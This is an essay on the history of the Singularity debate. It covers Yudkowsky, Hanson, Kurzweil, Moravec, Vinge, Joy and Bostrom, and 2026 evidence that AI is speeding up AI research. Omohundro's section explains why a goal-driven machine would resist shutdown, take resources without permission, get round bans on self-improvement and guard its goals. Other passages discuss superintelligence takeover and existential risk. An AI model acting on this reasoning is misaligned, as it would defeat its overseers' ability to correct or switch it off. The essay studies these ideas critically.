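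Yudkowsky's scenario of a superintelligence built in a basement has held up badly. Companies built today's leading AI systems with billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and several of them are improving their models at the same time, which is much closer to what Hanson expected. Even the standard for superintelligence has moved in his direction. According to i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report of June 2026 defines it as surpassing what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could achieve in ten years of work on one problem. But in 2008 and 2011 there was no machine that improved its own mind to test, so neither man could settle the point on which Yudkowsky's case rested.

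### What happens now that AI does AI research

AI systems now do enough AI research that outsiders can look directly for a loop in which machines build smarter machines, and the evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were being automated, but humans remained involved.

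AI was nevertheless writing more than three quarters of the laboratory's production code. These two findings are compatible. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of a research project's time, and running experiments and deciding what to try next take the rest. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have to save half of the total time.

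About seven weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

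His statement is hard to reconcile with the safety report unless a great deal changed in a few weeks or, as seems more likely, he was using a looser standard. AI can be a major factor in how a laboratory works without making the whole process significantly faster. He also had reason to emphasise progress when explaining a run of four model releases to a newspaper, while a company writing a safety report has reason to be cautious about announcing a dangerous speed-up.

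Evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points more clearly to acceleration. Staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

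METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

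So at one leading company, machines are probably helping people make better machines faster. That is good evidence that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but weak evidence of an explosion, because a process with k = ½ and one with k = 2 both speed up at first. Test scores also have no natural unit, so the shape of their curve depends partly on how the testers built the scale. The tests are becoming less informative too. METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills needed for AI research are getting harder to measure.

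The evidence on whether the gains will last is mostly secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, and he thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Hanson had expected leaks of such information to stop any one project from pulling far ahead.

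## How would such machines reshape the world?

The four best-known speakers on the Singularity agreed that it would transform the world, but disagreed about how. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that would gain control over matter through its own inventions. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. Moravec expected robots to take over physical work because companies and households would buy them, and Vinge thought nobody could describe the outcome. Critics replied that the need for experiments, materials and time limits people at least as much as a lack of clever ideas.

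### Chairs, chimpanzees and culture

In his short introduction of 2007, Yudkowsky argued that all technology, from agriculture to nuclear weapons, was a by-product of human intelligence, as were most of the objects around his listeners, including their chairs. Humanity, he said, had not risen to prominence by "lifting heavier weights than other species". He concluded that improving intelligence would matter far more than giving soldiers bionic arms, because it would improve the source of every other invention.

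The comparison with chimpanzees shows that something about the human brain is necessary, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a library learns nothing from the books. But modern technology appeared long after modern brains, which suggests that people also depend on shared knowledge. In a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's paper, Robin Hanson argued that general language was the decisive step, and credited humanity's success to the rapid spread of innovations in tools, farming and social organisation.

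Vinge gave a partial answer in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said that even Stone Age hunters must have looked "preternaturally fast" to the animals around them. People could learn a new way to hunt, while other animals had to evolve one. This is good evidence that intelligence brings power well before anyone has farms or factories. But hunters also taught their methods to one another, so the example does not show how much of their power came from intelligence and how much from culture.

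An AI would not have to repeat the long wait, because it could start by reading what people have already written. The human-chimpanzee comparison therefore gives no reason to expect a delay of thousands of years. It also doesn't show how much a further increase in intelligence would help a mind that already has access to that writing.

### Proteins by post

Yudkowsky illustrated his claim with protein folding. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Predicting the shape from the chain was a famous unsolved problem. In his example, a very fast AI solves it and emails a DNA string to a company, which makes the proteins and sends them back by courier. The proteins assemble themselves into a biological machine, which "builds a machine that builds a machine", and a few days later the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

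He introduced all this with the word "hypothetically". The steps vary a great deal in how much they assume:

| Step | What existed in 2007 | What the example assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI predicts how proteins fold | Cells fold them constantly, so there was an answer to find | Thinking about existing data is enough to find it |
| It designs new proteins for its own purposes | Researchers had designed a few fairly simple ones | Complicated designs work almost at once |
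| A company makes them and posts them | Companies sold this service | Someone mixes the contents as instructed |
| The proteins assemble into a working machine | Natural ones do, for example in viruses | New designs do so too |
| That machine builds others, up to nanotechnology | Theoretical designs | The designs work, and a protein machine can build them |

The timetable is a bigger assumption than any single step. A longer version of the example from the Singularity Institute allowed two days for delivery. At that rate, "a few days" leaves time for only one or two attempts. The engineer would have to be right almost the first time, so the example works only if a sufficiently good mind hardly needs experiments.

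Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had sat on Hofstadter's panel, attacked this assumption in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He accepted that someone would probably build a machine smarter than people, quite possibly before 2045, but thought "not much" would happen the next day. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, he argued, because much of the necessary data did not exist. Researchers would have to collect it through experiments on living things, which take days, months or years however quickly anyone thinks. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

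Vinge had already offered a reply of sorts in his 1993 paper. He argued that animals mostly solve problems at the speed of natural selection, which works by trial in the real world, while people can run the "what ifs" in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would bring a similar jump. But Kelly pointed out that researchers must check a simulation against the thing it imitates, and a check against a real cell can go only as fast as the cell does.

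Yudkowsky thought people badly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from little evidence. In *That Alien Message*, an essay from a few months before Kelly's, he guessed that a perfectly efficient mind watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Even if he was right, general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, and the mind would still have to find out which was true.

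Which side is right seems to depend on the subject. Engineers can design an aircraft largely by simulation because they have good equations for air and metal. Nobody has equations that good for the human body, and running a wrong model on a faster computer doesn't correct its errors.

### After the folding problem fell

A machine has since largely solved the part of protein folding that Yudkowsky's example starts with. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicted most of the structures in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Working out one structure in a laboratory could take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

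Yudkowsky was right that a machine could find the answer by computation, but AlphaFold was not a superhuman or general mind. It learned from the sequences of related proteins and from well over a hundred thousand structures that biologists had determined by experiment over half a century. Kelly's point about data holds up well, although a reader of his essay would probably not have expected the remaining step to be so quick once the data existed.

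The rest of the example did not follow. Researchers can now look up a protein's likely shape in seconds, and they design new proteins far better than they did in 2007. They still have to make each one, purify it and see what it does. A commenter on the website of Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, proposed central facilities to do this cheaply for everyone, and mentioned a company whose chip tests hundreds of proteins in parallel. Such facilities would let an AI try far more designs at once, but would not make any one cell grow faster.

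Biologists also can't predict much about what happens in a whole animal from a protein's shape. In one case quoted in the same discussion, scientists deleted the gene for a protein called Akt1 in mice. About 40 per cent died as newborns, and the rest seemed entirely normal. To predict a result like that without mice, biologists would want a "virtual cell", a computer model that behaves like a living cell, and then something much larger. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) still discusses virtual cells as a goal and suggests that the best path is probably to combine AI with physical models of how molecules move in a crowded cell.

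The website for Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares still defends the idea of nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* argues that a scientist in 1850 could not have guessed most of the next century's inventions but could have foreseen some, because scientists have foreseen many inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them. This is a reasonable defence of thinking about nanotechnology at all, but it fits rather awkwardly with a timetable of days, since the hardware in these examples came decades or centuries after the idea.

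### Kurzweil's merger

In his 2005 TED talk, Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with their technology rather than face "an alien invasion of intelligent machines". They would do so using nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, which doctors would first use to treat disease. Later the nanobots would enter the brain and communicate with its neurons. They could block the signals from a person's real senses and replace them with signals from a virtual world. People could also broadcast their sensations and emotions on the internet, so that others could "plug in" and experience being someone else. Most importantly, he thought, people would become far more intelligent.

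Ray Kurzweil expected the human body to change too. He called genes "little software programs" that had evolved when food was scarce, and he expected people to rewrite them. He also described a robotic red blood cell designed by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. A person who replaced a tenth of their red cells with these could sprint for 15 minutes without taking a breath, or sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours. Kurzweil predicted that by the 2020s, nanotechnology would let people make almost anything they needed from information and cheap raw materials. In questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he also predicted an end to pollution and poverty.

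Some of this abundance would make only modest physical demands. Kurzweil said that 0.03 per cent of the sunlight falling on the Earth would meet the world's energy needs in 2030. The Earth intercepts roughly 170,000 terawatts, so 0.03 per cent is about 50 terawatts, more than twice what the world uses now. The difficulty is making, installing and connecting the solar panels.

Kelly's objection applies to his medical examples. One involved a gene that tells fat cells to hold on to calories. Researchers switched it off in mice, which then ate as much as they liked, stayed slim and lived about 20 per cent longer. Laboratory mice live for only two or three years, so the researchers could wait for the result. Testing whether a treatment lengthens human life by a fifth takes decades, unless biologists first find a faster, reliable measure of ageing.

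Another of Kurzweil's examples was torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that blocks an enzyme involved in hardening of the arteries. While promoting his book, he said that the drug had essentially stopped the disease in a mid-stage trial and that Pfizer was spending a billion dollars on the final trials. In December 2006 Pfizer abandoned the drug because more patients died with it than without it. Earlier trials had shown that it raised blood pressure, which might have made a smarter mind suspicious, but it took thousands of patients to establish that the drug was killing people.

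It is also unclear what "merging" with machines would mean. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. The biological brain would then supply about one part in a billion. Kurzweil maintained that the result would still be a human civilisation. He may be right if memories and attachments carry over, but it is difficult to picture such a small part being in charge.

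How easily people could merge with machines may depend on how engineers build the machines. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain, and a copy of a brain might well connect to one. Yudkowsky used "AI" to mean "a mind that does not work like we do". *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a 2002 mailing-list post, complained that Kurzweil left out the possibility of building AI from an understanding of intelligence, because copying the brain was easier to defend on television.

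### Moravec's robots

Moravec was the only one of the four whose account started with housework. At Stanford in 2000 he observed that computers had begun to automate the paperwork, while people still did the cleaning, carrying and repairing. He expected a robot vacuum cleaner before 2010 that would explore its owner's house, build a map and empty itself at a docking station. Machines with arms would follow, and then four generations of "universal" robots over thirty or forty years:

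1. The first, about as capable as a lizard, would run a separate program for each chore.
2. The second, comparable to a mouse, would learn from good and bad results and adjust its behaviour.
3. The third would simulate the world and rehearse its actions before trying them. It would model people too, and know that its owner liked to watch *The X-Files*.
4. The fourth would add abstract reasoning, and test its plans in the simulator.

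In Moravec's account, sales of each generation of machines fund the next, and no superhuman inventor is involved. Companies would have little choice but to automate, because in a competitive market even a slightly better process lets one firm grow at another's expense. Moravec quoted an American business slogan of the 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate".

He also knew that automation had failed before. Companies tried to sell robotic cleaning machines in the 1980s, but a specialist had to map every room, and paying someone the minimum wage to push a machine around was much cheaper. His solution was a robot that made its own maps. Robots had improved since 1979, when a robot cart at Stanford needed about five hours to cross a thirty-metre room.

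Kelly's complaint about thinkism hardly applies to Moravec, who allowed decades for building, selling and learning from mistakes. At the symposium, Kelly objected on different grounds, saying that new species rarely replace old ones because it is easier to find a new niche than to take an occupied one. He thought people would redefine themselves rather than disappear. But Moravec was describing a market, where firms replace workers and each other all the time, so people could survive as a species and still lose most of their jobs.

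### What is cheap thinking worth?

Economists have a way to state the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Kelly. Suppose that production requires thinking, T, and physical work, W, and that both start at 1. If neither can easily replace the other, output might be

Y = 2TW/(T + W)

A thousandfold increase in thinking then raises output from 1 to 1.998, and no further increase can take it past 2. If thinking could replace physical work completely, output might be (T + W)/2 instead, and the same increase would multiply it by about 500. Which formula is closer to the truth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, the question from William Nordhaus that came up in connection with Kurzweil's curves.

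Max More, the Extropian, had put the point less formally in the 1998 discussion. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Companies had used computers for decades before anyone saw much improvement in productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, similarly said that a simple "resistive term" turns any singularity into an ordinary curve.

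Vinge answered Benford that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. That would solve the problem, but they would have to build the infrastructure first. In the 2008 interview with Orban, he supported the idea of very fast change by citing the Slammer worm, a malicious program that he said had spread to its accessible targets around the world in about 20 minutes. Slammer spread so quickly because people had already built and connected the computers.

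Recent economic work divides along the same line. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford expect automation to speed up growth, but slowly. They project that output in 2040 will be only about 4 per cent higher than without the acceleration, because "weak links", tasks that still depend on slowly improving human labour, hold back everything else. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. The economy then automates every bottleneck, growth follows the supply of computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

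These results conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo assumes away the weak links, which in the physical world would require robots much like Moravec's. In the first formula above, output can never exceed 2W, but robots that build robots would raise W itself. If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become a billion in about ten years. That would be extremely fast by economic standards, and a superintelligence might well shorten the doubling time. It would still take far longer than a few days, which is why Yudkowsky's example depends so much on nanotechnology, where the factory is microscopic and copies itself.

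### Opera and the flatworm

Vinge distrusted all descriptions of how such machines would reshape the world. In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview for Reason, he said that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Elsewhere he made a similar comparison with a goldfish.

Participants in the 1998 discussion attacked this claim more than any other. Hanson argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly. People can, so someone could probably explain a superior mind to them in general terms, even if slowly. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, pointed out that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, so it probably could not, for example, send signals faster than light. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' list, noted that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes, as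 when a butterfly flies away from a collector without knowing anything about collectors or nets.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was confident only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be harder to understand than past progress. He had also come to find a tamer picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person's but draws on extraordinarily good intuition. In 1982 Moravec had told him that the change would look smooth to anyone taking part, and added, "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge conceded to Orban that his event horizon might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

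The strong claim contradicts the promises. If people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they cannot know that it will have cheap energy and long lives, or that it will be dangerous. Nick Bostrom concluded in 1998 that someone who really believed the strong claim would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. The Long Now Foundation published an essay expressing concern that people who treat the coming decades as unknowable may start to regard haste as a virtue.

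Vinge was not entirely consistent about whether it was useful to speculate about life after the Singularity. *The Singularity and Schools*, from Education Futures, reports his view that discussing education after the Singularity was impractical. Yet he told his critics in 1998 that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death". When Reason's interviewer remarked that neither his work nor Kurzweil's seemed to guarantee a pleasant Singularity, Vinge agreed that his own offered "No guarantees."

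The milder claim still allows limited forecasts. People can say from physics that there is enough sunlight for everyone, and perhaps that a very capable machine could collect it. Kurzweil often presented this possibility as something that would happen. Yudkowsky distinguished what a machine could do from what it would do. He imagined an AI with nanotechnology, asked whether it would feed the hungry, heal the sick or instantly wipe out the human species, and said the answer probably depended on how its makers had built it.

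## Would the change be good for people, and could anyone steer it?

Around 2000, the argument about danger, which Bill Joy started, was mostly about what people would do with new technologies. By the end of the decade, it was increasingly about what a superintelligent machine might do, even if its builders meant well. Yudkowsky did much to start this later argument, although in 2000 he was urging people to build such a machine as fast as possible.

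### Joy's warning

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference and got a partial draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled him most describes a society that leaves more and more decisions to machines because they decide better, until people depend on them so much that switching them off would amount to suicide. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, but Joy reluctantly admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

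Joy's own argument concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and closely guarded information, so for decades only governments could build them. Joy thought the new technologies would need little besides knowledge. Their products could also copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many." A small group, or one angry person, could release an engineered plague, or tiny machines that consumed the living world (the "gray goo" of nanotechnology). Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". According to csy, he urged his Stanford audience to "avoid the democratization of evil".

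Joy also feared that robots could displace people without anyone misusing them. He quoted Moravec's comparison with South America, where mammals from the north displaced nearly all the native marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would similarly bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Moravec thought governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

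Joy's essay groups these dangers together, though they call for different remedies. His point about small groups applies much better to an engineered virus than to a superintelligent machine. Training today's leading AI models requires data centres that cost billions of dollars, so governments could find the people doing it more easily than Joy feared. Models released for download are harder to track because anyone can copy them.

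Joy considered two alternatives before he settled on relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The first was for people to spread into space, but most would be left behind, and those who went might take their problems with them. The second was to build shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere. Joy objected that such a system might attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body.

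Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by an international treaty in 1972. The Americans had reasoned that such weapons were expensive to develop but easy for others to copy. He accepted that checking compliance would be harder this time, because companies would do the work for profit and would want to keep it secret. He proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protections for intellectual property, and an oath obliging scientists to report violations.

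The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, so a stricter one might work, but the Soviet violation shows how much Joy's plan depended on verification, the part he had worked out least.

Joy campaigned for the idea. He had presented a short version to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, later published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). After the essay came out, he produced at least one follow-up article or talk a week, according to Manifest Tech, a technology website. He was still debating Kurzweil in December 2001, in the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001).

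### Immune systems and narrower bans

Moravec answered Joy from the same stage at Stanford. He said Alfred Nobel must have had similar worries about dynamite, yet societies had coped even though the knowledge of how to make it had spread everywhere. He compared this with evolution, in which the earliest organisms had no immune systems and developed them only after other organisms began to eat them. If someone released an engineered disease, he said, there might be "considerable damage", but the world would then mobilise a thousand times as many people as had created it. He put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero" because of competition between companies.

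But immune systems evolved through enormous numbers of deaths. A thousandfold advantage also helps less against something that copies itself. If it doubles every day, it grows a thousandfold in ten days, so the defenders have little time unless their defences can multiply too. At the symposium, Holland thought the important thing was to avoid unrecoverable mistakes, according to Craig Kaplan's notes in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). He also wanted bodies to regulate and discuss the dangers, as people had done with nuclear weapons.

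Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnologist on the panel, said it was too early to know whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders, and that only more research could settle it. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he was not sure. Joy then asked the audience about nanotechnology. One attendee, commenting below csy's summary, estimated that half raised their hands for attackers and a third for defenders. Merkle asked who thought more study was needed, and more than two thirds raised their hands. This was a good reply to Joy, but Merkle was assuming that the research is safe to do, which Joy disputed.

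In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) conceded much more to Joy than their public quarrel suggested. He said he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. They disagreed about how broad a ban should be. Kurzweil thought that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would deny treatment to millions of sick people and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only experts. He also thought no one could isolate the field, because it was the result of engineers in every industry making things smaller.

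Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists would agree never to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Under Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", a replicator would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but a terrorist would ignore it. Kurzweil's objection to broad bans, that only irresponsible people would then build the forbidden machines, applies here too. He therefore also wanted regulators, computer-assisted surveillance and technological defences.

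Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but defences had kept the damage well below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He expected a much more vigorous response to anything that could kill on a large scale. He was probably right, but no response could undo deaths the way a company can restore an infected computer from a backup.

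### The case for speed

Unlike Joy, who wanted to stop, Yudkowsky wanted to hurry. He argued in the *Principles* of 2000 that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He thought the most likely superweapon was nanotechnology used in war. He preferred the superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience".

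He also thought that delay would leave people now alive to die of old age. About 150,000 people die every day, and he expected a successful Singularity to end death, along with poverty, cruelty and every other misery he could name. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive.

His last argument was that suppression backfires, because if the Western democracies banned a technology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He did not object to keeping a finished weapon from spreading, but thought that refusing to develop one was suicide, as it would have been with the atomic bomb. He also feared that a politician who agreed to regulate nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI, and that enthusiasts for different technologies would waste their energy sabotaging each other.

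These arguments support building a superintelligence quickly only if it turns out well. But Yudkowsky wrote that even if a superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, dying to create something better might still be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He assumed that whatever replaced people would be better than they were, but within a few years he no longer believed this.

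### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In his 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed the reasoning behind his early confidence. In 1997, he had argued roughly as follows. Either life has a meaning or it does not. If it does, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they need a superintelligence to find it for them. If it does not, nothing is better or worse than anything else, so building a superintelligence does no harm. People can therefore ignore the second case and build a superintelligence.

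The argument leaves out a third possibility, that some things may matter a great deal to people but give a machine, however intelligent, no reason to care about them. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would feel compelled to do it. But a machine might understand human morality well and treat it as a fact about humans, much as a biologist can understand what a tapeworm needs without wanting to provide it.

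He gave up this assumption slowly. In 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as only a precaution. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the decisive moment, which came some time after he wrote a paper in 2002. He was working on a science-fiction story about a mindless physical device that forced certain outcomes to occur. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. Such a process needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a ranking of the outcomes. The model does not determine the ranking, so a very intelligent machine could pursue any goal, including filling the universe with paperclips.

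Yudkowsky then looked again at his 1997 design, which he had meant to work out the meaning of life. As far as he could tell, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

At the 2009 Summit, Anna Salamon explained the problem with a picture borrowed from Yudkowsky, which showed a vast space of possible minds with all human minds in one small dot. She concluded that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone and destroy almost everything people care about, while a controlled one could save them. The picture shows that a machine mind need not resemble a human one. It does not show how likely a dangerous mind is, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which may make them more like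 human minds than anyone expected in 2009, or may only make them good at sounding human.

Yudkowsky's institute set out to design the goals, which was harder than listing good things. Yudkowsky warned against building in a favourite political system, because the programmer might be wrong about what it would do to people. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined that a good superintelligence would set up a world that "works by better rules", fade into the background and finally disappear when nobody needed it. But he thought he had no right to program even that into a machine, since it was only one man's idea.

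The goals also had to last, because a machine that rewrites itself thousands of times could lose or distort them. Yudkowsky told audiences in 2007 that his own research was about keeping goals stable in a self-modifying AI.

### What almost any machine would seek

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a reason to worry about machines with ordinary goals. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) began with how badly people write programs. A $500 million rocket had blown up because a number was too big for its place in memory, and faulty software had given 28 cancer patients in Panama too much radiation. Omohundro was trying to build software that could write and improve itself, and the last part of his talk explained why a careless version would be extremely dangerous.

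He borrowed his model from economics. A rational agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a machine's only goal is to prove theorems, and it expects to prove a thousand a year for ten years. If its owner switches it off tonight, it will prove no more, so lowering the chance of that by one percentage point is worth a hundred theorems to the machine. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. The same is true of a machine with nearly any goal that takes time to achieve.

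More money, energy and computing power would also help a theorem-proving machine prove theorems, so it would tend to acquire them. Unless its goals gave some weight to other people's property, it would have no reason to ask permission before taking it. It would try to improve its own program, since that would make all its later actions more effective. If its designers forbade this, it might hire someone else to do the work or build a separate system with the improved design. It would also protect its goals from change, because it would judge any change by its current goal. If someone made it value poetry too, it would prove fewer theorems.

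Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said designers could counteract them by choosing the utility function carefully. He wanted machines to have "artificial wisdom", compassion, and respect for human rights and property. He explained why leaving those values out is dangerous, but said little about how to put them in.

It also applies only as far as a machine resembles his rational agent. In a comment on Yudkowsky's account of his awakening, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind maximises a utility function, and that the simplicity of the mathematics was no reason to build one that did. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not work that way. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to become more like this kind of agent anyway, because an agent that departs from the model can lose resources for nothing in return. Such a machine therefore has a reason to correct its inconsistencies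 if it notices them and can rewrite itself, but a machine that cannot rewrite itself might remain as inconsistent as people are.

### Risks without a second try

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, gave the 2006 Summit a way to compare such dangers. In the transcript *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he describes a risk by how many people it affects, how badly it affects each of them, and how probable it is. An "existential risk" is one that would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these disasters into four kinds:

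- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, for example through nanotechnological weapons or a badly programmed superintelligence.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently prevent them from becoming anything more.
- **Shrieks** give a small part of humanity's potential to the future and lose the rest. One example is a person who uploads their brain into a computer, enhances it repeatedly and takes over the world.
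- **Whimpers** are slow losses, in which a civilisation flourishes for a time and then gradually changes into something that nobody would have chosen.

One of Bostrom's crunches was a world government that permanently stopped technological progress. So by his definition, relinquishment could itself be an existential catastrophe if it went far enough and lasted forever, though he added that he was not arguing for or against international government.

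Bostrom also made an argument that serves as a reply to Moravec, though he did not present it as one. People learned to deal with fires, floods and epidemics by trial and error, and even the worst of these left survivors. An existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it, or no way to recover, so social immune systems that grow stronger after each attack would be no help against it.

He reported that the philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30 per cent over five centuries and the astronomer Martin Rees at 50 per cent over one century. His own estimate was 25 per cent. He admitted that such numbers were more or less arbitrary, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. The figures are also not quite comparable, because Rees was writing about the survival of present civilisation, which could collapse without everyone dying.

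Bostrom thought people were bad at caring about disasters on this scale. In one experiment, the average amount people said they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds hardly changed with the number of birds: $80 for 2,000, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

His reasoning can be set against Yudkowsky's 150,000 deaths a day, which come to about 55 million a year, or 0.9 per cent of the people alive in 2000. If a good superintelligence would end death and a bad one would kill everybody, a year's delay has to lower the chance of disaster by about one percentage point to be worthwhile, counting only people already alive. If future generations count too, as Bostrom thought they should, a far smaller reduction is enough. The deaths are therefore a good reason to avoid delay unless the delay allows a precaution that works. Yudkowsky's better argument in 2000, which neither arithmetic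 nor philosophy can settle, was that delay would raise the risk because a war with nanotechnology might come first.

What to do about all this was another matter. Bostrom said "we don't really know", and recommended more research, including research on Friendly AI.

### Caution in a race

By 2006 Yudkowsky was telling the Summit that it was "the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion", according to *The Explosion of Intelligence*. He no longer wanted to build a smarter-than-human machine first and find out afterwards what it would do. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising that he had to stop and say he was not ready. He wrote that "Nature was still allowed to kill you" even if you did everything you were supposed to do.

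Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He understood the plan as solving Friendliness first and then building a powerful AI. He thought that anyone working without a concrete design would miss important things, and that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He concluded that Yudkowsky's small group was unlikely to finish first, and that if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

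Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was not a part to be added to a finished machine: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He also thought researchers would not see how hard the problem was until they stopped watching their rivals. Another commenter concluded that "we're all doomed" if Legg was right that Yudkowsky's group would probably not be first.

Legg was right about who would get ahead. The companies that build the leading models worked on capability and safety at the same time, and the institute did not build the first powerful AI. But Legg was predicting who would win the race, while Yudkowsky was asking whether anyone would survive once someone won. If both were right, the only remaining hope was to slow the race down, which is roughly what Yudkowsky came to believe.

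### Smarter people, or people as they are

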